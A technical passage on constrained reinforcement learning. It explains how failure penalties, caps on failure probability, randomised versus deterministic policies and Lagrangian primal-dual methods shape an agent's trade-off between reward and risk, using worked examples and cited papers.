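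Adding the same amount to every reward also changes how much risk is worth taking. When failure ends the episode, a policy collects the extra reward only while it survives. In a problem of fixed length without failure, the addition would change every policy's return equally and leave the best policy the same. If the ten-round game pays 1 more for each completed round, a slow round earns 2 and a successful fast round earns 3. The difference is still 1, but the agent now hurries in only the last three rounds, and the saturation point falls to 0.271. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this effect for discounted problems in which each violation lowers the probability that the process continues. In these problems, adding a constant to the reward adds a single term to the objective, proportional to the probability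 of survival.

Future reward can also be negative. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain of four states in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. In the version without randomness, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. Without a cap on risk, the best policy goes straight to the unsafe state, for a total reward of −1 instead of −2. If the agent may choose between the two routes at random, its reward curve is $v(\delta) = -2 + \delta$, which rises all the way to a cap of one. A small penalty per step, which designers commonly add to make an agent finish quickly, can therefore make failure more rewarding than success.

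*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose accumulated reward is also their budget, and which must stop when it reaches zero. It proves sufficient conditions under which an agent with a small budget picks the action most likely to keep it going, and argues that long horizons eventually meet these conditions. Near the end of the horizon, an agent with a small enough budget can instead prefer the action with the best upside, however bad its downside. In one computed example, the agent stopped choosing the risky action as the horizon was lengthened from 100 to 200 steps.

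### Making failure more expensive

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $c$ from the reward whenever the agent fails. Failure now costs the penalty as well as the future, so the test in the ten-round game becomes

$$0.8 > 0.1\,(W + c),$$

where $W$ also takes account of any later penalties. In the last round $W$ is zero, so a penalty above 8 makes even that round too risky to play fast. The agent never hurries, and the plateau starts at a cap of zero.

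Raising the penalty lowers the saturation point in steps. At $c = 4$, the agent hurries in the last four rounds and fails 34.4% of the time. This follows from the slopes of the original reward curve, because a penalty acts exactly like a multiplier. The fourth fast round adds 4.28 units of reward per unit of risk, which is more than the penalty, but the fifth adds only 2.76. The curve's initial slope is 8, so once the penalty reaches 8, taking risk no longer increases reward net of the penalty.

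Several papers work out how large a penalty has to be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays $C$ at every later step. An unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, and the agent can always avoid failure by acting safely. After an unsafe action, it earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ for ever. If it stays safe, it earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that safe actions are always better if

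$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H = 20$, the penalty threshold is 7.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about a million at $\gamma = 0.5$. An agent with a lower $\gamma$ needs a larger penalty because it gives less weight to a failure twenty steps away.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for deterministic systems where failure, once unavoidable, happens within a bounded time. If the penalty for failure is above some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and earns the most reward of any safe controller. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, but they warn that a very large one may cause numerical problems or poor exploration.

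Where chance plays a part, the least risky policy may still fail sometimes. For undiscounted problems that end at a goal or in an unsafe state, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a reward for unsafe states below which every optimal policy minimises the probability of failure:

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and $C$ (no longer the penalty above) measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. The penalty must be large if episodes can be long or if actions have little influence on safety. This bound can only be a worst case, although the paper presents it as exact, because no penalty is necessary if the agent can get more reward by reaching the goal than by failing.

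A penalty has no effect on an agent that never bears it. In the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an agent can lose no more than its remaining budget. Their example is an assistant with a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But because the assistant can lose only 10, its own averages are 8 and 9, so it gives the extreme answer. Raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice. The designer would instead have to raise the reward for a safer action, such as asking the user for more detail.

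### Infinitely costly failure

*Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kim, Thakker and Agha-mohammadi, 2019) proves that as the cost of failure goes to infinity in an undiscounted problem, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest probability of failure. The robot in this problem is unsure of its position, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Minimising cost is equivalent to maximising reward, since cost is negative reward.

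The theorem assumes that a run ends when the agent reaches the goal or fails, that the goal has no cost, and that policies are deterministic. Let $J^F$ be the cost of failure and $\rho(\pi)$ the failure probability of policy $\pi$. The policy's expected cost is its expected ordinary cost, such as time and energy, plus $J^F \rho(\pi)$. Dividing this sum by $J^F$ does not change which policy has the lowest cost. As $J^F$ grows, the ordinary cost divided by $J^F$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $\rho(\pi)$. This requires the ordinary cost to be finite, which rules out policies that may let the agent wander forever.

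The argument would not hold with discounting, because later failures would count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 50% chance of failing at step 300 carries a penalty of about $0.025\,J^F$, while a 10% chance of failing at step 1 carries a penalty of $0.099\,J^F$. However large $J^F$ is, the agent prefers the later failure, even though it is five times as likely.

The limit also removes any reason to choose the quicker of two equally safe policies. A large finite penalty avoids this. In a finite problem, any penalty above the initial slope of the reward curve makes the agent minimise risk first and maximise reward second. The curve that includes the penalty is then flat from its left end, which is the lowest failure probability any policy can reach and may be well above zero.

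### When play continues after a failure

Suppose instead that a failed fast round earns nothing but the game goes on. A fast round then has an expected reward of 1.8, compared with 1 for a careful round, so the agent hurries in all ten rounds. The chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.651$, so reward stops rising once the allowed risk reaches that level. The agent would also hurry in every round it plays if each failure made it miss the next three rounds for repairs. Those three rounds are worth at most 5.4, and caution is better only if a failure loses the agent more than 8.

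This change also affects how the agent behaves under a tighter cap. If the cap covers only the chance of ever failing, an agent that has already failed has no reason to be careful. Under a 10% cap, it can play the first round fast, then play slow if that succeeded and fast if it failed. It earns 11.52 this way, compared with 10.80 if it saves its one fast round for the end. Ayton and Williams treat failure as the end of the mission partly to avoid deciding how an agent should act afterwards. Massiani and colleagues note that their result about penalties still holds when failure does not end play, but the penalty must be larger to offset what the agent can earn after failing.

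### A prize that requires destruction

Some problems have no plateau. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action that earns 1 and a fatal action that earns 5. Under a cap $\delta$ it can take the fatal action with probability $\delta$, so

$$v(\delta) = 1 + 4\delta.$$

The curve is a straight line up to $\delta = 1$. Giving the agent ten such choices, with the fatal action ending the episode, does not create a plateau. The agent does best to act safely nine times and take the prize on the last choice, when there are no later rewards to lose, so the curve is $10 + 4\delta$. But if surviving the last round earned a further reward of more than 4, the prize would not be worth taking, and the curve would be flat from $\delta = 0$.

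In this example, a penalty for failure cannot make the agent prefer a moderate level of risk. The agent always takes the prize when the penalty is below 4 and never takes it when the penalty is above 4. At exactly 4, every probability of taking it gives the same return. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are a poor substitute for a nonzero cap on risk. Even with the correct penalty, a policy that exceeds the cap can score as well as the best policy that stays within it.

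### A second limit

An agent may also have to keep within a limit on fuel or time. Suppose each fast round in the original game burns one unit of fuel, and the tank holds three. The agent does best by playing the last three rounds fast, which gives a return of 11.88 and a failure probability of 27.1%. Raising the cap on failure probability above 27.1% doesn't increase the return, whereas without the fuel limit the return stops rising only when the cap reaches 46.9%.

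With the cap at 27.1%, adding a fourth unit of fuel leaves the return at 11.88, as does raising the cap without adding fuel. Adding the fourth unit and raising the cap to 34.4% increases the return to 12.19. A designer who tests one limit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured a milder form of this interaction. They trained a simulated car to reach goals, with separate budgets for driving through hazards, touching vases and moving vases. These budgets limit accumulated cost instead of the probability of failure. With all three at zero, the average return was −0.33. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 gave 2.36, and raising only the budget for moving vases gave 6.58. Raising both gave 13.30, a gain of 13.6, compared with 9.6 for the two separate gains combined.

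In the theory, each limit has its own multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the agent as maximising its reward minus the sum of all the limited quantities, each weighted by its multiplier. According to *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024), only limits that the optimal policy meets exactly can change this modified reward. If fuel runs out before the agent has used its permitted risk, the multiplier for risk is zero.

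A second limit can also raise the saturation point. If only slow rounds burn fuel, the tank holds enough for two of them, and the agent must play all ten rounds, then it has to hurry in at least eight. Its lowest possible failure probability is 57.0%, and its reward curve is flat above that level.

### When more permitted risk adds reward

Raising the cap adds no reward if no policy allowed by the new cap and all other limits earns more than the current best. This is the case when:

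- the safest policy is also the most rewarding;
- every remaining risky action would put more future reward at stake, on average, than it gains;
- the agent already takes every risk that pays;
- the reward includes a penalty for failure at least as large as the initial slope of the reward curve without it;
- another limit, such as fuel, rules out every riskier policy that would earn more.

Raising the cap does add reward if it admits a policy that earns more. For an agent that may randomise, this is true of every achievable cap below the saturation point. The following conditions put that point higher or make it more likely that a risk will pay:

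- the safe action earns much less than the risky one;
- little of the episode remains, or the agent discounts later rewards heavily;
- failure costs little because play continues or the agent does not bear the loss;
- surviving has a negative value, for instance because each further step costs something;
- the agent can get a prize only by failing, and the prize is worth more than the future it gives up.

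## Can reward stall before the true plateau if the agent may not randomise?

Yes, reward can stall early if the agent may not randomise. A deterministic agent in the ten-round game can choose only how many rounds to play fast, so its lowest possible failure probabilities are 0, 10%, 19% and 27.1%. Under a cap of 15%, it does best to play one fast round at the end, which earns 10.80. Two fast rounds would earn 11.42 but fail 19% of the time. An agent that may randomise can play two fast rounds with probability 5/9 and one otherwise, which fails exactly 15% of the time and earns 11.14 on average.

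The best deterministic reward increases in steps as the cap rises. It stays flat until the cap allows a better policy, and then it jumps.

| Cap | Best deterministic reward | Best randomised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.00 | 10.40 |
| 10% | 10.80 | 10.80 |
| 15% | 10.80 | 11.14 |
| 18% | 10.80 | 11.35 |
| 19% | 11.42 | 11.42 |
| 25% | 11.42 | 11.76 |
| 45% | 12.37 | 12.41 |
| 46.9% | 12.43 | 12.43 |

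The two columns agree at every corner of the reward curve, because deterministic policies reach the corners. The saturation point is one of these corners, so in a finite problem a ban on randomising does not move the true plateau, but it does add flat stretches before it. Between 10% and 19%, permitting more risk does not increase the deterministic agent's reward, but only because no deterministic plan has a risk in that range.

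The steps can be much wider and higher when the agent has few options. Suppose a rover makes a single choice between three routes. The valley earns 1 and never fails, the slope earns 4 on average and fails 10% of the time, and the ridge earns 10 on average and fails 20% of the time. A tester who raises the cap from 10% to 19% finds that the best deterministic reward stays at 4, and may conclude that allowing more risk would not increase it. At 20% the reward jumps to 10. A rover that may choose at random between the valley and the ridge earns $1 + 45\delta$ on average, which is 9.55 at a cap of 19%.

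Steps may disappear when actions are continuous. A deterministic agent that can set its speed to any value can often adjust its risk smoothly. But if it must go either round an obstacle or through a gap, a step can remain.

### One random choice is enough

An agent needs very little randomness to get from the staircase to the reward curve. Zadorojniy and Shwartz quote a theorem from Altman's book for problems with $K$ constraints. If some policy satisfies all the constraints, there is an optimal policy for which

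$$\sum_s \big(\text{number of actions the policy may take in } s \;-\; 1\big) \le K.$$

With a single cap, the agent therefore has to choose at random in at most one state, and between only two actions there.

The theorem follows from counting the equations in the linear program. The program has an optimal solution at a corner, where there are no more non-zero unknowns than equations. Each state has one flow equation, and the cap becomes one more equation when we add an unknown for the unused risk. Each state that the agent may visit takes up one non-zero unknown, for the action chosen there, which leaves one to spare. If the policy uses the whole cap, the spare unknown can go to a second action in one state. If some risk is left over, the unused risk takes the spare unknown, so the policy is deterministic and an agent on the plateau never needs to randomise.

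In the ten-round game with a cap of 15%, the agent plays the first eight rounds slow, the ninth fast with probability 5/9, and the tenth always fast. An agent with a second limit, such as one on average fuel use, may have to randomise twice.

Randomising doesn't increase reward when a limit must hold in every possible run, because every option the agent might draw must satisfy the limit by itself, so the agent can simply pick the best one. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves this for limits on cumulative cost at every moment, and *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same point about a worst-case limit at each step. If the limit applies only to the average cost, the agent can sometimes earn more reward by randomising between a safe action and a more rewarding one that would break the limit by itself.

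### Drawing lots once or at every visit

An agent can draw lots once, before the episode, and follow the selected deterministic policy to the end. Or it can draw again whenever it reaches the state where it randomises. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, use the fact that the two methods can reach the same combinations of average performance and risk. They study missions of fixed length, including ones with continuous states and actions, and show that the best policy under a cap is a lottery between at most two deterministic policies. If these fail with probabilities $\delta_1 < \delta_2$, the agent should choose the riskier one with probability

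$$w = \frac{\delta - \delta_1}{\delta_2 - \delta_1}.$$

To find the two policies, they put a price on failure and repeatedly halve the range in which the right price can lie.

If the agent tosses more than once in an episode, it may need different odds to keep the same averages, as with the fair coin in the ten-round game. Even when the averages match, the risk is spread differently across episodes. If the agent tosses once to choose between always slow and always fast, half the episodes have a 65.1% risk of failure and the other half have none. If it tosses in every round at the adjusted odds, every episode begins with a 32.6% risk.

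### How much reward the ban costs

An early comparison by Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, found large gaps between deterministic and randomised policies. A robot moves through a grid maze, sensing nearby walls but not knowing its exact position or heading. Some cells contain tasks that may bring a reward or a penalty. Risk is the probability that the discounted payoff falls below 10. At a risk bound of 0.41, the deterministic policy earned 645 and the randomised one 1,167. In a smaller maze with a bound of 0.3, they earned 107 and 696.

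The planner that produced these numbers had five seconds for its first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one, so the results compare two versions of a time-limited search, not two exact optima. In theory, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, there is no limit to how much worse a deterministic policy can be than a randomised one. If the ridge in the rover example earned a million, a deterministic rover with a 19% cap would still earn 4.

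*Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (AlSaqabi, 2026) uses real traffic data to schedule roadside radio units that exchange safety messages with passing cars at four intersections in Kuwait City. A unit saves energy by sleeping, but a car that arrives during a sleeping hour has a 7% chance of getting a late reply. The cap allows late replies for 1% of cars. At the second intersection, penalising late replies produced one schedule with a rate of 1.04% and another with 0.32%. The first breaks the cap, and the second leaves about two thirds of it unused. By the formula above, a lottery that used the first schedule 94% of the time and the second otherwise would meet the cap exactly.

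AlSaqabi rejects randomised schedules as undesirable for infrastructure and instead repairs the schedule that exceeds the cap, cancelling its sleep decisions one at a time. At the second intersection, cancelling one decision lowered the rate to 0.973%, so there was a good deterministic schedule that the pricing method had not found.

In the rover example, a price $\lambda$ per unit of failure probability makes the slope worth $4 - 0.1\lambda$. The slope beats the valley only if $\lambda$ is below 30, and the ridge only if $\lambda$ is above 60, so no price makes it the best choice. Under a cap of 15%, pricing without randomisation selects the valley and earns 1, the best deterministic choice earns 4, and a lottery earns 7.75. A stall in reward can therefore come from the ban on randomising, from the way the algorithm searches, or from both. In Kuwait, the reported energy savings varied by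 about 14 percentage points depending on how finely the model divided traffic into levels, but by less than 1.7 points after the repairs.

Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty in grid worlds where the best policy mixes a fast route with a safe one. One of their learning algorithms subtracts weighted costs from the reward, so each policy it computes is deterministic. To compensate, the agent follows a running average of all the policies computed so far.

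### Tossing a coin between two actions

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study policies that toss a biased coin between two actions in each state, where both the actions and the bias depend on the state. They prove that some policy of this form is optimal under mild continuity conditions. Their cap is stricter than a cap on the whole episode from one starting point, because the probability of leaving the safe region within the next $T$ steps must stay below the limit from every safe state. This amounts to a separate constraint for each state, which is why the agent may need a coin in all of them. When the cap is zero, a deterministic policy is enough.

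In a test of this idea, a point had to travel to a goal past dangerous regions while random disturbances pushed it off course. At a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy went round the danger and earned a mean reward of 0.87. The coin-tossing policy earned 1.83 by sometimes crossing between the dangerous regions and offsetting that risk with a more cautious detour the rest of the time. The advantage disappeared at around 22%, where the cap was loose enough for a deterministic policy to cross every time, so the deterministic policy's reward rose in a step even though movement was continuous.

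Shen and colleagues also combined pairs of policies that standard learning algorithms had trained for Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with a limit on expected cost. As the theory predicts, mixing raised the reward only over ranges of the limit where the trained policies' reward curved upwards. The published procedure chooses between the two policies at random at every step, but its formula averages the returns of two complete policies, which corresponds to choosing once per episode. Choosing at every step and choosing once per episode can give different risks, even with the same odds.

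### Why the best deterministic policy is hard to find

Banning randomisation also makes planning harder. A linear program can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

The difficulty is the same as in packing a knapsack, where one must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose an agent starts each episode at one of three equally likely sites and can use a risky method there. The method gains 7 with a 4% chance of failure at site A, and 5 with a 3% chance of failure at sites B and C. If the chance of failure over the whole episode is capped at 2%, the failure chances at the sites where the agent uses the method can add up to at most 6%.

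Site A offers the most reward per unit of risk, but under the 2% cap, choosing it leaves too little risk for B or C. The average gain is then 2.33, whereas skipping A and choosing both B and C gives 3.33. If the cap rises to 2.33%, the best choice is A with either B or C, so the agent must drop B or C to make room for A. With many sites, a planner may have to compare a huge number of combinations. An agent that may randomise doesn't need to compare them. It takes sites in order of reward per unit of risk and uses the risky method at the last one only some of the time. Under the 2% cap, it always takes the risk at A and does so two times in three at B, for an average gain of 3.44.

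Planners often write the deterministic problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with an added yes-or-no variable for each state and action. Ayton and Williams warn that this program becomes exponentially harder to solve as the number of these variables grows.

Accepting an approximately optimal policy avoids much of the difficulty. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm for finding a deterministic policy that meets a single constraint and, under mild conditions on the rewards, comes as close as desired to the best deterministic reward. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The algorithm handles limits on expected cost, which include a cap on the probability of terminal failure.

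*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mc Mahan, 2025) extends this to several constraints at once, which may be of different kinds. With two or more constraints, finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, so the algorithm relaxes the constraints instead of the reward. The policy it finds earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies the constraints, but may exceed each limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The algorithm is also the first polynomial-time approximation for limits on the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. It gives each state an allowance of future cost, lets the agent divide that allowance among the possible next states, and rounds the amounts so that there are few cases to compare.

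A designer who cannot tolerate any risk above the cap can run the algorithm with the cap lowered by $\varepsilon$. But reward rises in steps as the cap rises, so even a small reduction in the cap can lower the guaranteed reward. In the ten-round game, lowering the cap from 19% to 18.9% reduces that reward from 11.42 to 10.80.

### The dispute over randomising

Ayton and Williams use deterministic policies in their mission planner, although they accept that the optimal policy may be randomised. They cite arguments that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, especially with several agents, and add that mission planners can interpret and repeat a deterministic policy more easily. A randomised policy is also hard to check from the agent's behaviour, because a single risky action does not show whether the agent used the right probabilities.

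Drawing lots once addresses much of this. After the draw, the agent carries out an ordinary deterministic plan, which operators can inspect, send to every other agent and repeat. Operators have only two plans to check in advance, and a record of the draw shows which one the agent had to follow. An operator with many robots doesn't need to draw lots. In the ten-round game, the operator could tell five robots out of nine to play two fast rounds and the other four to play one. The fleet would then fail 15% of the time and earn 11.14 per robot.

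Another compromise is to use randomness only in training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching it off before deployment. Training noise helps an agent explore, but it doesn't replace randomising between options after deployment. Once the noise is off, an agent with a few separate options again gains reward only in steps as the allowed risk increases, with flat stretches between them.

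The remaining objection is that the cap limits only the average risk. Schmid and colleagues point out that their formulation averages safety and cost over infinitely many attempts from the same starting state, and that it suits tasks that restart and repeat, unlike a single spacecraft landing. Under a 15% cap in the ten-round game, the draw has a 5/9 chance of selecting a plan that fails 19% of the time, and everyone involved would know this before the mission began. An operator who wants every plan used to meet the cap has to use a deterministic policy and accept a reward of 10.80.

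## How do agents trade failure against reward while keeping to a cap?

The linear program gives an exact answer, but it requires every transition probability and a variable for every pair of state and action. In a large or unfamiliar problem, the agent has to approximate. One method penalizes failure and adjusts the penalty until the failure probability is within the cap. Another tracks how much of the allowed risk remains during the episode. The agent can also search through possible futures, using a learned estimate of how likely each one is to end in failure.

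### Adjusting a price on failure

Pricing methods put the reward and the cap into one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\Pr_\pi[\text{failure}] - \delta\big).$$

At a fixed price the term $\lambda\delta$ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest $L$ is the one with the highest reward minus penalty. The designer rarely knows the right price in advance. Primal-dual learning finds it along with the policy, by repeating two updates:

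$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L(\pi_\theta, \lambda),$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(\Pr_{\pi_\theta}[\text{failure}] - \delta)\}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ are step sizes. The first update adjusts the policy to increase reward minus the penalty. The second raises the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ when the agent fails more often than the cap allows and lowers it, but never below zero, when the agent fails less often.

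In the ten-round game, suppose the cap is 30%, $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta_\lambda$ is 10. For simplicity, assume the agent finds its best policy for each value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes again.

| Updates so far | Price ($\lambda$) | Fast rounds | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 46.9% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 5 | 41.0% |
| 2 | 2.78 | 4 | 34.4% |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4 | 34.4% |
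| 6 | 4.54 | 3 | 27.1% |
| 7 | 4.25 | 4 | 34.4% |
| 8 | 4.69 | 3 | 27.1% |

The penalty for failure never settles, but keeps moving back and forth around 4.28. Just below that value, the agent plays four fast rounds and exceeds the cap. Just above it, the agent plays three and leaves some of the cap unused. A smaller step size makes the penalty swing less, but the policy still switches between three and four fast rounds.

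The failure probability still averages 30% over many updates, because the penalty for failure stays within a narrow band and its rises and falls must cancel in the long run. The agent plays four fast rounds after 39.8% of the updates, the same share as in the best lottery between the two policies. An operator could achieve this average by saving all the policies and drawing one at random before each episode. An operator who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a failure probability of either 27.1% or 34.4%.

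With a cap of 60%, a penalty for failure that starts at zero stays there, because the best policy without a cap fails only 46.9% of the time. If the penalty starts higher, it falls to zero. Primal-dual learning can therefore reach the plateau in reward without being given the cap at which it begins.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gave an early version of this scheme for neural network policies. Its algorithm, RCPO, subtracts the cost $c_t$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward at every step, so the agent learns from $r_t - \lambda c_t$ as if it were an ordinary reward. The weight changes much more slowly than the policy. In the theory, the ratio of the weight's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes much.

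RCPO discounts the failure penalty when it trains the policy, but it updates the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty's weight, using the real constraint measured over complete episodes. Discounting therefore affects how the agent learns without changing the failure probability at which the multiplier stops moving. Tessler and colleagues tried caps of 1% and 50% in a grid world modelled on a Mars rover, where hitting a rock ends the episode and shorter routes pass more rocks. With both caps, RCPO learned faster, and with less variation between runs, than a version that estimated the whole Lagrangian from complete episodes.

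RCPO provably converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies it. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy earns the most reward possible under the cap, so RCPO may keep to the cap and still end up below the reward curve.

RCPO trains a single critic, a network that predicts the future penalised reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), current methods of this kind usually train two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost. When the penalty weight changes, an agent with two critics only has to combine their predictions differently, whereas a single critic has to relearn its predictions.

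### Stopping the oscillation

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object to guarantees that hold only for an average of past policies, because the average can satisfy the constraint while individual policies break it. One of their remedies adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a small quadratic term in the penalty weight. In the ten-round game, the agent would no longer switch abruptly from four fast rounds to three. Its probability of playing fast with four rounds left would change smoothly with the penalty weight, so both the probability and the weight could settle. They prove that the latest policy, not just the average, converges to an optimal policy for the constrained problem.

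*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) caps the probability of ever failing. Its method adds information to the state so that the cap becomes an ordinary cost constraint, then alternates between solving for the policy and updating the penalty on failure. For the systems it covers, the method converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and satisfies the cap.

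In practice, these methods are still sensitive to how fast the penalty weight changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that the choice of step size for this weight often made RCPO and a similar method unstable, or led to a poor balance between safety and reward. The problem grows when the limit has to hold from every state, because each state then needs its own penalty weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a neural network produces these penalty weights, adjusting the network for one state also changes the penalty weights for others, which amplifies the oscillation.

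*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradual update of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ with a direct calculation. For a fixed policy, the value of $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 if the expected cost is below the limit and $\lambda_{\max}$ if it is above. The multiplier therefore jumps from one extreme to the other as the cost crosses the limit, even with perfect measurements. Adding $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to the objective removes the jump, and $\lambda$ then rises from zero in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the limit.

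Their method, SDLA, also uses a second estimate of cost, $m(\lambda)$, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. With expected cost $c$ and limit $d$, a price strictly between its two bounds satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big).$$

The price can therefore become positive before the policy breaks the cap. This gives early warning, but it can also penalize risk when the best policy is already under the cap. In the ten-round game with a cap of 60%, the best policy has $c = 0.469$, so the correct price is zero. But if the weighting is weak, $m(0)$ is also close to 0.469, and SDLA sets a positive price because the sum of the two is well above 0.6. This does no harm while the price stays below 1.06. A higher price would make the agent give up a fast round that was worth playing.

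Yu and colleagues' bounds show the same tension. As $\beta$ grows, the bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit shrinks, but the bound on lost reward grows. They obtain the exact optimum only if $\beta$ matches a value that depends on the unknown optimal price. In practice, the method did well on HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks with a limit on average cost. It earned more reward than a human baseline in six of eighteen settings while staying within the limit.

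### What a fixed penalty can and cannot do

The agent's behaviour changes only in steps as the penalty rises, which makes it hard to avoid all this by choosing one penalty and keeping it fixed. In the ten-round game, every penalty between 0 and 1.06 gives the same policy, so doubling the penalty from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.05 to 1.08 lowers the failure probability by six percentage points. No range of penalties gives a failure probability of 30%.

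This is consistent with duality theory. If the agent may randomise, the highest value of $L$ at the optimal multiplier equals $v(\delta)$, and every policy that is optimal under the cap attains it. But other policies may attain it too, and some of them may break the cap or earn less reward than it allows. With a multiplier of 4.28 in the ten-round game, playing three fast rounds and playing four both score 10.72 after the penalty, as does every lottery between them. Only a lottery with the right odds earns the most possible under a 30% cap, and an agent that knows only the multiplier has no reason to prefer it. Ding and colleagues use the name "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the optimal multiplier turns the capped problem into an ordinary one.

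Where allowing more risk of failure no longer raises reward, the correct penalty for failure is zero. With no penalty, the policies that tie for best include one that presses the button after the last round, and this policy exceeds even a loose cap.

*Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves the guarantee for a cap on failure in continuous time, assuming that the best controller's failure probability changes continuously with the size of the penalty. This rules out jumps like those in the ten-round game. If the failure probability passes from above the cap to below it, some penalty must give exactly the cap, and keeping the penalty fixed at that size would work. The guarantee can fail when the transition probabilities are themselves uncertain and the policy has to be safe for all plausible values. *Rectified Robust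 Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which even the best penalty leaves a gap between the penalized problem and the constrained one.

If the agent may not randomise, there may be no penalty for failure at which the right action scores highest, even in a tie. Ayton and Williams give an example with a single choice between three actions. A plan with expected reward $x$ may fail with probability up to $0.004x$, so plans that earn more are allowed a higher chance of failure. Action 3 breaks this limit, and action 2 is the right action because it earns the most of those that satisfy it. With a penalty below 125 the agent chooses action 3, and above 125 it chooses action 1. At exactly 125, actions 1 and 3 tie, and action 2 still scores less than either.

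Like the slope in the earlier choice between valley, slope and ridge, action 2 earns less than a lottery between the other two options that has the same probability of failure. The example is therefore a decisive objection to penalties only if the agent must be deterministic, since an agent that may randomise would not choose action 2 anyway.

Ayton and Williams also object that the right penalty depends on the rewards, and they know of no way to estimate it beforehand. The designer has to solve the problem with one penalty, compute how often the resulting policy fails, and try again with another.

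### One penalty, many failure probabilities

A penalty that suits one situation may be badly wrong in a similar one. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, tested this with a vehicle that crosses a square from corner to corner while random disturbances push it off course. The square contains a rectangular obstacle, and the planner minimises control effort plus a penalty for each time step the vehicle spends inside it. The researchers kept the penalty fixed and moved the obstacle to 100 random positions.

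| Penalty | Lowest failure probability | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.375 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.122 |

With a penalty of 10, the vehicle went round the obstacle in some positions and drove straight through it in others. Moving the obstacle changes how much effort a detour takes, and so how much extra effort is needed to reduce the risk by a given amount. The same penalty therefore leads to a different balance of effort and risk for each position. Even with a penalty of 100, the risk varied more than thirteenfold between positions.

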